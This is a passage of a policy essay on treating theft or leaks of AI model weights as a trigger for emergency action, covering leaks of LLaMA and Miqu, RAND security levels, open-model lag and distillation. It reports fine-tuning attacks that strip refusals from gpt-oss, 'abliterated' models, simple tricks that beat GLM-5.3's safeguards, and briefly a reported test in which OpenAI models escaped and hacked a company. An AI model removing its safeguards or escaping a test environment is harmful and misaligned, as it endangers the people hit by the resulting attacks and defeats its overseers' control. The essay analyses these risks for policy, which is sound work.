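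They compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level. A model rated High in biology could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the others. On tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and about three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1, an open model that was already available. The hacking version improved little. In simulated networks, where a model has to chain together the steps of an attack, neither it nor o3 solved anything without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers reviewed the work and agreed that the altered model fell short of High in both biology and hacking.

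OpenAI then released the weights. It knew that the refusals would not last, and it justified the release by the model's limited abilities and the existence of comparable open models. The tests therefore give reassurance about gpt-oss in August 2025, but very little about other models or later dates. Wallace and colleagues expected that, if progress continued, even small open models might reach the High level.

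They also list reasons why a real attacker might do better than they did. Their training data was small and patchy, their tools were simple, and they never tried putting back the biological documents that OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI was judging a product it wanted to release, although SecureBio and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave feedback. However, Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same hostile training, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available.

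### What a failed attack proves

All these studies report resistance as the amount of effort needed to defeat the safeguard, measured in steps, tokens or dollars. Nobody expects a safeguard to hold forever, because someone who can change every weight can in principle turn the model into any other model of the same architecture and size. Casper and colleagues say that anyone can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so defenders can only hope to make doing so "sufficiently onerous".

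A safeguard can't make misuse harder than building a similar model from scratch, because an attacker can always ignore the weights and do that instead. A perfect safeguard would make misusing the stolen weights as hard as building that model, so the weights would give the attacker no advantage for the dangerous purpose.

The experiments tested attacks far smaller than the one OpenAI considered. The fine-tuning attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour for each. OpenAI allowed its hypothetical attacker a million dollars or more, though for a much larger model. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the model's original training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many, and that anyone able to run 100 could almost certainly run more.

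They think good data may be the main obstacle, since the question set and its accompanying documents cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. This would hold back a novice more than a state, which may already employ experts and would then need less help from the model.

A test done with limited effort can show only the minimum danger that released weights pose. Let D(e) be the greatest danger someone could produce from the weights with effort e. Testers who put in effort E try some of the possible attacks and report the most dangerous result, T. T can't exceed D(E), and it is lower if the testers missed a more dangerous attack. Someone who puts in more effort than E can produce at least D(E). A low T therefore doesn't rule out greater danger, at effort E or above, though a high T does prove that the weights are dangerous.

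The number of attempts matters too. Suppose one attack setting in a hundred would succeed, and the testers try 40 at random. They have about a two-in-three chance of missing every setting that works. An attacker who tries 400 on an unmonitored private copy has about a 98% chance of finding one.

Only one person has to defeat a safeguard, because that person can post the altered weights for everyone else to download. People already do this with models whose refusals they have removed. A safeguard that stops 99 out of 100 attackers therefore protects the public only if the hundredth keeps the altered weights private.

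Stephen Casper worked on *TamperBench*, *Deep Ignorance* and the review of open problems, and helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, so these sources are less independent than their number suggests. But OpenAI and the Tsinghua team had strong reasons to want safeguards that hold, and OpenAI still removed its own safeguards almost completely.

### Judging the weights as an attacker would have them

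A proliferation trigger needs a finding that the model is dangerous, and these experiments bear on which version testers should examine. In one OpenAI test on the stages of making a biological weapon, the published gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. The altered version scored above OpenAI's estimate for human experts, which was about 20 per cent. A government that has just heard of a theft needs to know what the thief can get from the model by altering it, and the published version's score only measures what a customer gets.

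The finding should therefore assume that refusals and external filters are gone, and that whoever holds the weights has given the model tools and some further training. In its model card, OpenAI accepts much of this for open releases and calls for tests of the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the weights. The argument is at least as strong for closed models, because their developers can rely on filters and account bans that no longer apply once the weights are stolen, and so have less reason to build lasting safeguards into the weights.

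Such tests take time and specialists, so they have to be done before the weights are lost. If the imaginary company had tested only the version its customers used, the model might have refused to attack hospital networks and passed. The government would then have known on 2 June that the weights had been stolen, but not whether the theft mattered. Test results can also go out of date, because people who have the weights may discover better ways to use them. A rule could require developers to repeat the tests every few months for as long as a model's weights are worth stealing.

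The drafters would also have to specify the attacker. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project, proposes that testers do this in advance under six headings, including technical skill, money and time. Without such limits, testers would have to assume an attacker with unlimited resources, and every capable model would count as dangerous. Zhang quotes the machine-learning researcher David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A rule that demanded proof of safety would therefore turn every loss of a capable model's weights into an emergency. But because one skilled attacker can share a modified model with everyone else, the assumed budget should be closer to OpenAI's million dollars than to the cost of a weekend's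 computing.

The irreversibility claim would be much weaker if a safeguard survived that kind of attack. A convincing test would use a model near the frontier and an independent team that knew exactly how the safeguard worked. The team would have its own data and tools, and a budget that was a substantial fraction of the training cost. If the altered model still gave no more dangerous help than people could already get elsewhere, and later teams also failed, there would be much less reason to recall the copies, even though recalling them would still be impossible.

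A partly effective safeguard would also help. In the earlier worked example, the benefit of responding to a spread was four times the cost. If a safeguard cut the probability of catastrophe by more than three-quarters, whether or not the government responded, the benefit would fall below the cost and the government would do better not to declare an emergency. Even a safeguard that only delayed the thief by three months would give hospitals that time to repair their networks.

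Filtering biology material out of training data is the closest experiments have come so far to making released weights safe. Filtering looks harder for hacking, because much of the material that teaches a model to attack software also teaches it to defend software. Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an open problem. A rule might eventually treat the loss of a well-filtered model as an emergency because of the risk of cyberattacks, but not because of the risk of biological weapons.

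## Thefts and leaks of weights so far, and how they are detected

To use proliferation as a trigger, someone must also establish that the weights have been leaked or stolen. This was easy in the two best-documented leaks of large language models, because somebody posted the weights publicly. A theft is much harder to detect if the thief keeps the copy private, and there is almost no public record of such thefts.

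### LLaMA and Mistral

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four versions with between 7 and 65 billion weights. CyberScoop reported that Meta gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. A week later, someone posted a link to the whole package on the message board 4chan. According to Futurism's *Loose Lips*, the source was most likely someone Meta had given early access, which would make the incident a leak rather than a break-in.

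The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file pass pieces of it on to one another. Someone asked Meta, through the company's GitHub page, to add a link to the torrent. Users also reposted the weights on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta sent takedown requests. Vice described one copyright notice, and the GitHub repository named in it went offline. Takedowns did little to stop the torrents, which have no central host that can remove the file.

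Three months later, in June, two senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to ask how the company had assessed the risks. According to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), a press release from Hawley's Senate office, they thought Meta's vetting had been minimal and complained that LLaMA was now available "to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight". Their concerns included fraud, malware and harassment. Experts who spoke to VentureBeat saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI. Six weeks after the letter, Meta published LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

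By then, people had built many models on LLaMA. Researchers at Stanford had fine-tuned the smallest version into a chatbot called Alpaca within weeks, for a few hundred dollars. But academics could get the weights from Meta by applying, so we can't attribute all of these models to the leak. Nobody appears to have traced serious harm to the leaked copies.

In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu-1-70B. Users argued about where it came from until Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked an old Mistral model, as VentureBeat reported. The copy was quantised, meaning its weights had been rounded to save memory. It also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer recognise its own model.

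Mistral had built the model on Llama 2, so the leak added less to what people could already download than the leak of a wholly secret model would have. Still, The Decoder reported that it equalled or beat Mistral's best openly released model in most early tests, and that on one benchmark only GPT-4 did better. Nobody appears to have traced serious harm to this leak either.

RAND bases its count of one irreversible leak, or arguably two, on these cases. Neither would have set off a proliferation trigger, because nobody had found a dangerous capability in either model.

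### Incidents in 2026 that people could mistake for weight theft

There appears to be no publicly confirmed theft or leak of a frontier model's weights from 2025 or 2026, although a case could have gone unnoticed. Several incidents superficially resemble one, but most of them are easier to repair than a theft or leak of weights.

In March 2026 a configuration error at Anthropic exposed nearly 3,000 unpublished files, including a draft announcement of its model Claude Mythos. Two outside security researchers found the files, and the magazine Fortune alerted the company, according to Techzine's *Details leak on Anthropic's "step-change" Mythos model*. Mint's *Meet Claude Mythos* said the model itself "has been leaked", although only descriptions of it had been. The same month Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. This code contains no model weights,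 but News Anyway's *Inside Anthropic’s Race to Contain the Leak of the Code Behind Claude* (2026) called it "the code behind Claude AI".

In April a small group of users on the chat service Discord reportedly gained access to the AI model Mythos on the day Anthropic announced that only selected companies would get it. *Rogue Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Dangerous New Mythos AI* (Landymore) relayed what a source had told Bloomberg. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier. As described, the group could use the model but had no copy of the weights, so Anthropic could in principle cut off the group's access.

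Criminals also steal access to models in bulk. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reported that the security company Symantec set up a decoy AI service and logged more than 127,000 outside requests to it. A victim of this kind of theft can change its passwords and close the security gap.

Losing know-how is different from losing weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a valuable training method can pass to a rival in a brief conversation. The method may improve the rival's next model, but the rival still has to train it. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reported that some American officials also use the word "stealing" for distillation, in which a company trains its model on the replies of another company's model without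 obtaining that model's weights.

Outsiders often noticed first, which is a little worrying. A journalist's inquiry alerted Anthropic to the exposed files. In November, researchers found that attackers had been stealing users' prompts from three firms that host AI models. The theft had gone on for months, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). But the sample is skewed, since a company that discovers and stops an intrusion by itself has little reason to tell a reporter.

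### Why the lack of a known catastrophe proves little

Two strong models have leaked and nothing terrible happened. This is the obvious objection to emergency powers for stolen weights, and it is decent evidence against treating every leak as an emergency. The senators' fears about LLaMA seem large compared with any harm investigators have since traced to it.

The LLaMA leak is poor evidence about dangerous models. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, listed LLaMA as better than GPT-3, a model from 2020, on all the tasks in its comparison. A model at that level could write a fraudulent email, but it could not have run an attack on a hospital network from start to finish. If a leaked model can't cause a catastrophe, the absence of one doesn't show what a more capable model would do.

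Two cases would be too few to judge the risk, even if the models had been dangerous. In the earlier worked example, a spread without a government response leads to catastrophe one time in ten. At that rate, two spreads in a row would avoid catastrophe 81 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Even if half of all spreads led to catastrophe, two in a row would avoid it a quarter of the time.

Smaller harms could also have occurred without anyone connecting them to the leaks. The developer has no record of how a private copy is misused, and the victim of a scam usually can't tell whether a model wrote the message, or which one.

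The largest gap in the record is thefts by states. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also cited research that most groups capable of long, stealthy intrusions go undiscovered for years. An estimate based only on known cases would therefore be too low, though nobody can say by how much. The lack of public reports does not prove that thefts have happened.

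### Who could take the weights and what a developer could notice

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and matched each class with a security level, from SL1 to SL5, that should usually stop it. It drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. RAND recommends more monitoring at higher levels, and each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

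| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Monitoring it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who aim at nobody in particular | A record of access to sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Logs of every sensitive interaction, and a watch on copies of the weights across the network |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies and insiders | Staff who review sensitive activity, automatic alerts for unusual behaviour, frequent searches for signs of a break-in, and decoys |
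| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware protection for the logs, and automatic alarms that watch them |

SL5 is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND thought that even those states rarely mount such operations, but that their money, skill and secrecy make the attacks very hard to resist. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND study, proposes a national effort to reach that level, which suggests that he doesn't think American developers have reached it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* offers a first set of detailed requirements, and aims only for security that "could plausibly thwart" such an attack.

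The levels describe prevention, so they give only a rough guide to detection. A developer at SL2 might well have a log entry for a theft by one of its own engineers, even though RAND left insiders out of the threats that SL2 covers and called them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. But regular review of sensitive activity starts at SL3, so below that level the entry could go unread for months. A state agency may also be able to alter the log, which is why RAND wants hardware to protect it at SL4.

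RAND's experts agreed much more about what weak attackers could do than about what the strongest could do. RAND examined 38 routes to the weights and judged that eight were feasible only for state-level attackers. It also assumed that these attackers have some routes that outside experts don't know about, which a developer can hardly set alarms for.

A terabyte of weights takes a little over two hours to leave a building at a billion bits per second. For SL4, RAND recommends hardware that limits how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. At an illustrative limit of a million bits per second, the same terabyte would take about three months. That would give staff far longer to notice an attempted theft, and might give a government time to act before it succeeds.

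None of this would have caught the two known leaks as they happened, because Meta and Mistral had given their weights to other people, and a developer's logs don't cover its customers' computers. When many organisations hold a model, its weights are only as secure as they are at the least secure organisation, and the developer may first learn of a theft or leak from a message board.

### A posted file that may be a hoax

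Some time after the Claude Code leak, an anonymous user created a Hugging Face page for what the user described as an Anthropic model copied partway through training. The claim is unverified. According to burner22, in *numbat*, the model has about 14 trillion weights in 772 files totaling 7.72 terabytes. The page lists only one of those files.

The details are consistent. At four bits each, 14 trillion weights take up 7 terabytes, plus some overhead for the storage format. Hugging Face's automatic description gives the model 6.8 trillion weights, possibly because it counts each byte as one weight when a byte holds two four-bit weights. But a competent hoaxer could do the same arithmetic, and the uploader says the codename "numbat" had already come out with the source code in March.

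A company's name on a file isn't evidence that the file contains the company's model. In the spring of 2026, somebody posted a fake OpenAI model that installed password-stealing software, with a description copied almost word for word from the real one. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reported that it reached the top of the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, though the attackers had probably inflated that number. So a government can't take a high download count as proof that a model has spread widely, or that there is a model at all.

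Suppose an official has to judge a posting of this kind, and that 2 per cent of such claims are true. Suppose also that a real leak would come with details this convincing nine times in ten, and a hoax three times in ten. The probability that the claim is true is then

(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.3) ≈ 0.06.

In the earlier worked example, a response to a real spread cost 10 and brought an expected benefit of 40. If a response to a hoax brings no benefit, the government should respond only if the probability that the weights are out is at least 25 per cent. At 6 per cent, it should check whether they are out instead of declaring an emergency.

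A developer that cooperates can check quickly by comparing the posted weights with its own. Two models trained separately have almost unrelated weights, even if their layout is the same. In a sample of a million weights, the correlation between two such models would typically be about 0.001 by chance, whereas a rounded copy would have a correlation close to 1 with the original. An exact digital fingerprint of the file would be less useful, since rounding the weights changes the fingerprint completely. Rearranging the weights could make the comparison harder, but a leaker who wants to be believed has no reason to do that.

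The government would still be relying on a company with strong reasons to deny a loss. A rule could require developers to deposit a small sample of each dangerous model's weights with an agency in advance, enough to test a posted copy but far too little to run the model. If even one posted file out of 772 matched, it would prove that somebody had accessed the weights, although nobody could run the model from that file alone. Investigators would then have to ask who had the other 771 files.

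### A theft that nobody notices

Suppose the imagined company's staff overlook the intruder's traces on 2 June, and the thief works for a foreign intelligence service and does not post the weights. The first sign of trouble is then the attack on the hospitals on 20 September. Even that may not reveal the theft, because the hospitals' technicians see an intrusion but cannot tell which model planned it. The government's proliferation trigger makes no difference in this case, because nobody detects the theft before the attack.

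How often this would happen depends on a race between discovery and use. Let D be the average time until somebody discovers a theft, and U the average time until the thief uses the weights for an attack. If each event is equally likely to come on any day, whatever has happened before, the chance that discovery comes first is

U / (U + D).

If a criminal group needs six months to prepare an attack and its theft takes one month to discover, the chance is 6/7, or about 86 per cent. If a state needs a year and its theft takes three years to discover, the chance is 25 per cent. These times are invented, but three years is consistent with RAND's remark about intrusions that last for years.

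If the government learns of only a fraction f of spreads in time to act, and does nothing about the rest, the proliferation trigger's expected cost in the earlier comparison is 28 − 6f. The capability trigger's is 22.5, so the proliferation trigger is better only if f is above about 0.92. The detection rate in the criminal example is slightly below that. With the poor detection in the state example, the expected cost rises to 26.5, which is not much better than waiting for harm. This is a serious weakness, because the thief who is hardest to detect may also be the most capable of doing damage.

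### Logs, copies and intelligence

Logs can be the quickest way for a government to learn that weights have been lost. They are strong evidence of theft if they show that an account read the weights and that a matching quantity of data left the network shortly afterwards. Evidence that an intruder reached the right computers is weaker, and companies and officials will disagree about whether it counts. A log with no sign of theft proves little if the intruder could have edited it. A deadline for reporting thefts is also of limited use if it runs from discovery, because a company that doesn't look for thefts may never have to report one.

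A copy that matches the original is the best proof that weights have escaped. This proof usually comes late, because someone must first post the copy, offer it for sale or leave it where investigators can seize it. A match also doesn't reveal who took the weights. If the developer gave each permitted holder a copy with a different watermark, investigators could identify the holder whose copy got out, but that holder may not have leaked it.

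Intelligence reports may be the only evidence that a state has stolen a model's weights. An agency might intercept officials discussing the stolen model, or recruit somebody who has used it. The government may then know about the theft before the company does, and may hesitate to tell the company for fear of exposing the source. A president who declared an emergency on such evidence would be asking Congress and the public to accept a claim they could not check.

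Identifying an attacker can take longer than detecting the attack. Hugging Face discovered the July 2026 break-in without knowing who was responsible, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Models Escaped and Hacked a Company in Cybersecurity Test Gone Wrong* reported. Its staff suspected that the attack had required a frontier model. About a week later, OpenAI announced that its own models had done it. A foreign spy agency would not announce its role, but to use IEEPA, a president has to identify a threat with a substantial foreign source. The company in the example could prove on 2 June that its weights had been stolen, but the government might still need weeks to find evidence that the thief was foreign.

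## Open release: the lag behind closed models and whether it should count

If an intruder steals a closed model's weights, a comparable model may be public within months anyway, because other companies keep publishing models that are nearly as good. A government has less reason to treat the theft as an emergency if such a release is close. The size of this effect depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones, and researchers' estimates of that lag differ by several months.

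### How far behind open models are

In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026), Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of the research organisation Epoch AI estimate that the best open models were on average four months behind the best closed models between 1 January and 28 May 2026. They used an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day in that period, they found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than the best open model available that day. Their test is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5 per cent of resampled versions of the data. If they required the open model to have a higher score outright, the lag would be six months.

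Both figures may be too low. Edwards and Emberson note that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers tune them to the public ones. A LessWrong post, *how far behind are open models*, estimated that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Companies also hold back some of their strongest closed models, so the lead time, which starts when a capability first appears in a controlled model, is longer than any lag measured from public releases. An intruder may steal one of these models before anyone outside the company has used it.

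For a proliferation trigger, the lag in dangerous capabilities matters more than the lag in general ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, compared two Chinese open models with earlier closed ones. On 70 short hacking tasks, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it.

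AISI summarized this as a lag of four to seven months, shorter than the six to ten months it found in its 2025 tests. That range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro, which did worse on the network than a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier even when new. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and they contain no defenders.

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, and for a few days the lag seemed to have almost vanished. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding. The lag appeared larger in hacking. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a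 week after the announcement. The first two rows below come from ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, and the third comes from the simulated company network.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on ExploitBench | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws that gave full control of the target | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

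Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, a separate evaluation by the security company Irregular, found Kimi K3 much more reliable over long attacks than earlier open models, although it had no verified success on a harder set of problems.

Other estimates of the lag vary. Alexander Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on hacking. Digital Watch reported in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* that DeepSeek V4 was eight months behind in general ability, based on tests that CAISI ran in April. But Raschka (2026) found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model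 in December, was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November.

Estimates of the lag differ partly because people measure it on different days. Raschka counts back from the day of an open release to the first day a public closed model had the same score. Between open releases the lag grows by a day every day, so by 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Edwards and Emberson average over every day, which gives a longer lag than measuring only on release days. The day-by-day figure is closer to what a government needs when it has just learned of a theft, although the date of the next open release would be more useful.

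The lag also depends on policy. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that it could grow to nine months because the United States had tightened access to rented chips and American companies had made their models harder to imitate. Three to nine months is probably a fair range for general ability, but the lower end looks doubtful for hacking.

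### What a leak costs when an equivalent is coming

Suppose a capability first appears in a closed model on day 0, an equivalent open model will appear on day A, and the closed model's weights leak on day t, before A. The leak makes the capability widely available A − t days earlier than the open model would have.

In the imagined case, testers found the dangerous capability on 15 March and the government heard of the theft on 2 June. If an equivalent open model were released four months (120 days) after the testers' discovery, it would appear on 13 July, 41 days after the government learned of the theft. Anyone could then have downloaded a model capable of the 20 September attack on the hospitals more than two months before it happened, so the theft might have made no difference. With a lag of six and a half months, the open model would appear on 26 September, 116 days after the government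 learned of the theft and six days after the attack, so the theft would look like the cause.

The lag can also decide whether a response is worthwhile. In the earlier worked example, responding to a spread had an expected benefit of 40 and a cost of 10. Suppose the benefit builds up evenly over a year, and the response consists only of hunting for the stolen copies, so it achieves nothing more once an equivalent model is public. If that release is 41 days away, the benefit is 40 × 41/365, or about 4.5, and the government would do better not to act. If it is 116 days away, the benefit is about 12.7, and acting is worthwhile. The break-even point is 91 days, which is well within the range of the published estimates.

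Repairing hospital networks, unlike chasing copies, is just as useful once the open model arrives. A short lag is therefore a strong reason not to spend much on chasing copies, but only a weak reason not to strengthen defences.

A government shouldn't rely too heavily on this evidence. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. Kimi K3, an open model, is close to the frontier in general ability but far behind in hacking, the skill that made the closed models dangerous. A government would need to know the lag in that skill, and there may be too few tests to estimate it.

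The argument is also partly circular. An equivalent model will be public in four months only if some company releases it, and governments might be able to influence that decision. If officials excuse each leak because an open release will follow, and each open release because a leak came before it, they will never find a reason to act.

### Time to prepare defences

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, argued in 2025 that governments should make more use of lead time and worry less about prolonging it, because each capability becomes cheaper to reproduce and holding it back would take increasingly intrusive controls. Governments and companies can prepare during what she called the "adaptation buffer", the interval between the first model with a capability and the point at which almost anyone can have it. AISI similarly argues that defenders against hacking who have access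 to the best closed models can look for weaknesses before attackers have models as good.

In April 2026 Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start by releasing Claude Mythos Preview only to a selected group of them, through a programme called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. It also reports that the head start lasted about five months, because by late September anyone could download GLM-5.3, which could build complete working attacks by itself. In the paper's tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time.

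Fasano and colleagues wrote this for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and has a commercial interest in showing that open models are unsafe. They cite CAISI, which had also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open model for hacking. But Barry's estimate suggests that the head start was not quite over, because six to seven months before September is February or March, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 may be able to do the same kind of thing as Mythos Preview, but less well.

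Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, looked at fixes for the Firefox browser that its developers had published but not yet delivered to users. GLM-5.3 worked out the flaws from the published fixes and turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. So publishing a fix before users receive it can help an attacker who has a good enough model.

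A leak shortens this period. Suppose defenders need 60 days to find and fix a flaw in hospital software, and hospitals need another 60 to install the fix. With a lead time of 150 days, they finish a month early. If somebody steals the model on day 56, as in the imagined case, the thief has it before any hospital has installed the fix. The defenders also won't know to hurry unless somebody detects the theft and tells them.

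A proliferation trigger can therefore be used to tell defenders that their deadline has moved, even if the weights can't be recovered. For much of this, a warning is enough. A government would need special powers only if hospitals and software companies were too slow to act on the warning, or if it wanted to pay for work they couldn't afford.

### Distillation

A capability can also spread through distillation, which doesn't require copying the weights. The developer of a "student" model collects answers from a stronger "teacher" and trains the student on them. Companies often do this legitimately, for example to make a cheaper version of their own model. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* describes an adversarial kind, in which the developer uses false accounts to collect the answers and violates the teacher's terms of use.

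In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so individual accounts may not have stood out. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours. The figures are Anthropic's own, and several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress.

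Nobody outside the companies knows how much a student gains this way. If each exchange contained 10,000 tokens, a generous guess, 16 million exchanges would come to 160 billion tokens, less than 1 per cent of the 20 trillion in the earlier example of a large training run. The answers may be far more useful per token than ordinary text, but the student's developer still has to do most of the training. Distillation therefore helps companies that can already build a strong model, unlike stolen weights, which are useful to anyone who can run the model.

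Distillation also seems to pass on some abilities better than others. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to improve Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that this would explain the uneven test results. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would have few examples of hacking to learn from. The explanation is plausible but untested. Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking ability, and Fable 5 came out only in June, leaving at most about six weeks for distillation before Moonshot announced Kimi K3.

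If the explanation is right, a developer's filters protect dangerous abilities from distillation but not from theft, since a thief gets the model without its filters. A leak would then do more harm than the general lag suggests, because open models that catch up through distillation would still lack those abilities.

Distillation would not set off a proliferation trigger, because no weights leave the developer's control. It also has no obvious date, since the exchanges accumulate over months. The Just Security article nevertheless proposes following export restrictions on the three companies with a national emergency under IEEPA over foreign misappropriation of American AI capabilities. The emergency's first targets would include the executives and engineers involved, the brokers who supplied the accounts, and the sale of American cloud computing to the companies for training. If the companies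 persisted, the government would freeze their assets and block their dealings with Americans.

These measures cannot remove what a student model has already learned, but they might weaken or delay its successor, which is a more realistic aim than recalling weights. According to the article, the Chinese government could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals, so the emergency could have serious consequences.

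### The dispute over open release

Distillation also set off the main political fight over open models in 2026. In late July, less than a week after Kimi K3 appeared, the White House hinted at sanctions and a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, then published the letter against restricting open weights. According to *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* on the Japanese site @IT, Google and OpenAI were missing from the original signatories but signed the next day, and 235 companies had signed by that weekend. Anthropic was not among the signatories that CBS News counted.

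The letter's main security argument is that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use. Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in, in which it fell back on one of Zhipu's GLM models, supports this. The benefit is real, but this is one case, and a closed model with looser limits for verified defenders could have done the same work. Project Glasswing worked that way, though a company that lacks access when it is attacked has no time to apply. The model Hugging Face used was also already public, so the case shows that existing open models are useful but is weaker evidence on whether a much more dangerous one should be released.

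The companies also argued that openness lets more people find and fix vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a few days later that open weights were at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop. Zhang points out that an attacker needs only one way in while a defender has to close all of them, which is one reason to agree with Amodei about hacking. Both sides have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips on which people run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

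People who want an open model without refusals don't have to alter one themselves. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", which means that somebody has removed the model's tendency to refuse. Peter Garraghan, who founded the security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open model has such a version. Mindgard took only a week to get an earlier Kimi model to produce recipes for nerve agents without changing its weights, though this doesn't prove that the recipes work. A licence that forbids harmful use is unlikely to stop anyone who wants to try. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points to allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open models despite an explicit ban in the licence.

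Both sides often appeal to *marginal risk*, meaning the risk a model adds to what people can already do without it. If R(S) is the risk when the public has the set of models S, the marginal risk of releasing a model m is

R(S ∪ {m}) − R(S).

OpenAI reasoned this way when it compared gpt-oss with other open models before publishing it. The test is sensible, because a model that adds nothing to existing dangers does not justify emergency action. But it requires people to agree on the baseline, which Zhang notes they often can't do. It also ignores how small increases add up. If a rule allows any release that raises the yearly probability of a catastrophe by less than one percentage point, ten companies could in turn publish models that each raise it by 0.8 points. Every release would pass, but together they would raise the probability by eight points.

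The lag makes it harder to choose a baseline. A company could claim that its model adds almost nothing because a rival will publish an equivalent in four months. If the rival can make the same claim, both publish and neither is held responsible. A rule for publishers should therefore compare a model with what is public today and ignore future releases that the same rule could prevent. A government deciding how to respond to a theft should instead count the releases it expects, including those it would rather not see, because they limit how long its response will do any good.

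In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, advised against restricting open weights for the time being. It told the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act if the evidence changed. That advice was reasonable then. According to Özcan and colleagues, Epoch AI estimated that year that open models were between 5 and 22 months behind closed ones, depending on the task. But being ready to act requires a rule about when to act. Zhang found in June 2026 that governments had no clear mechanism for this, and a proliferation trigger could be one.

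### Whether theft and release should have the same legal effect

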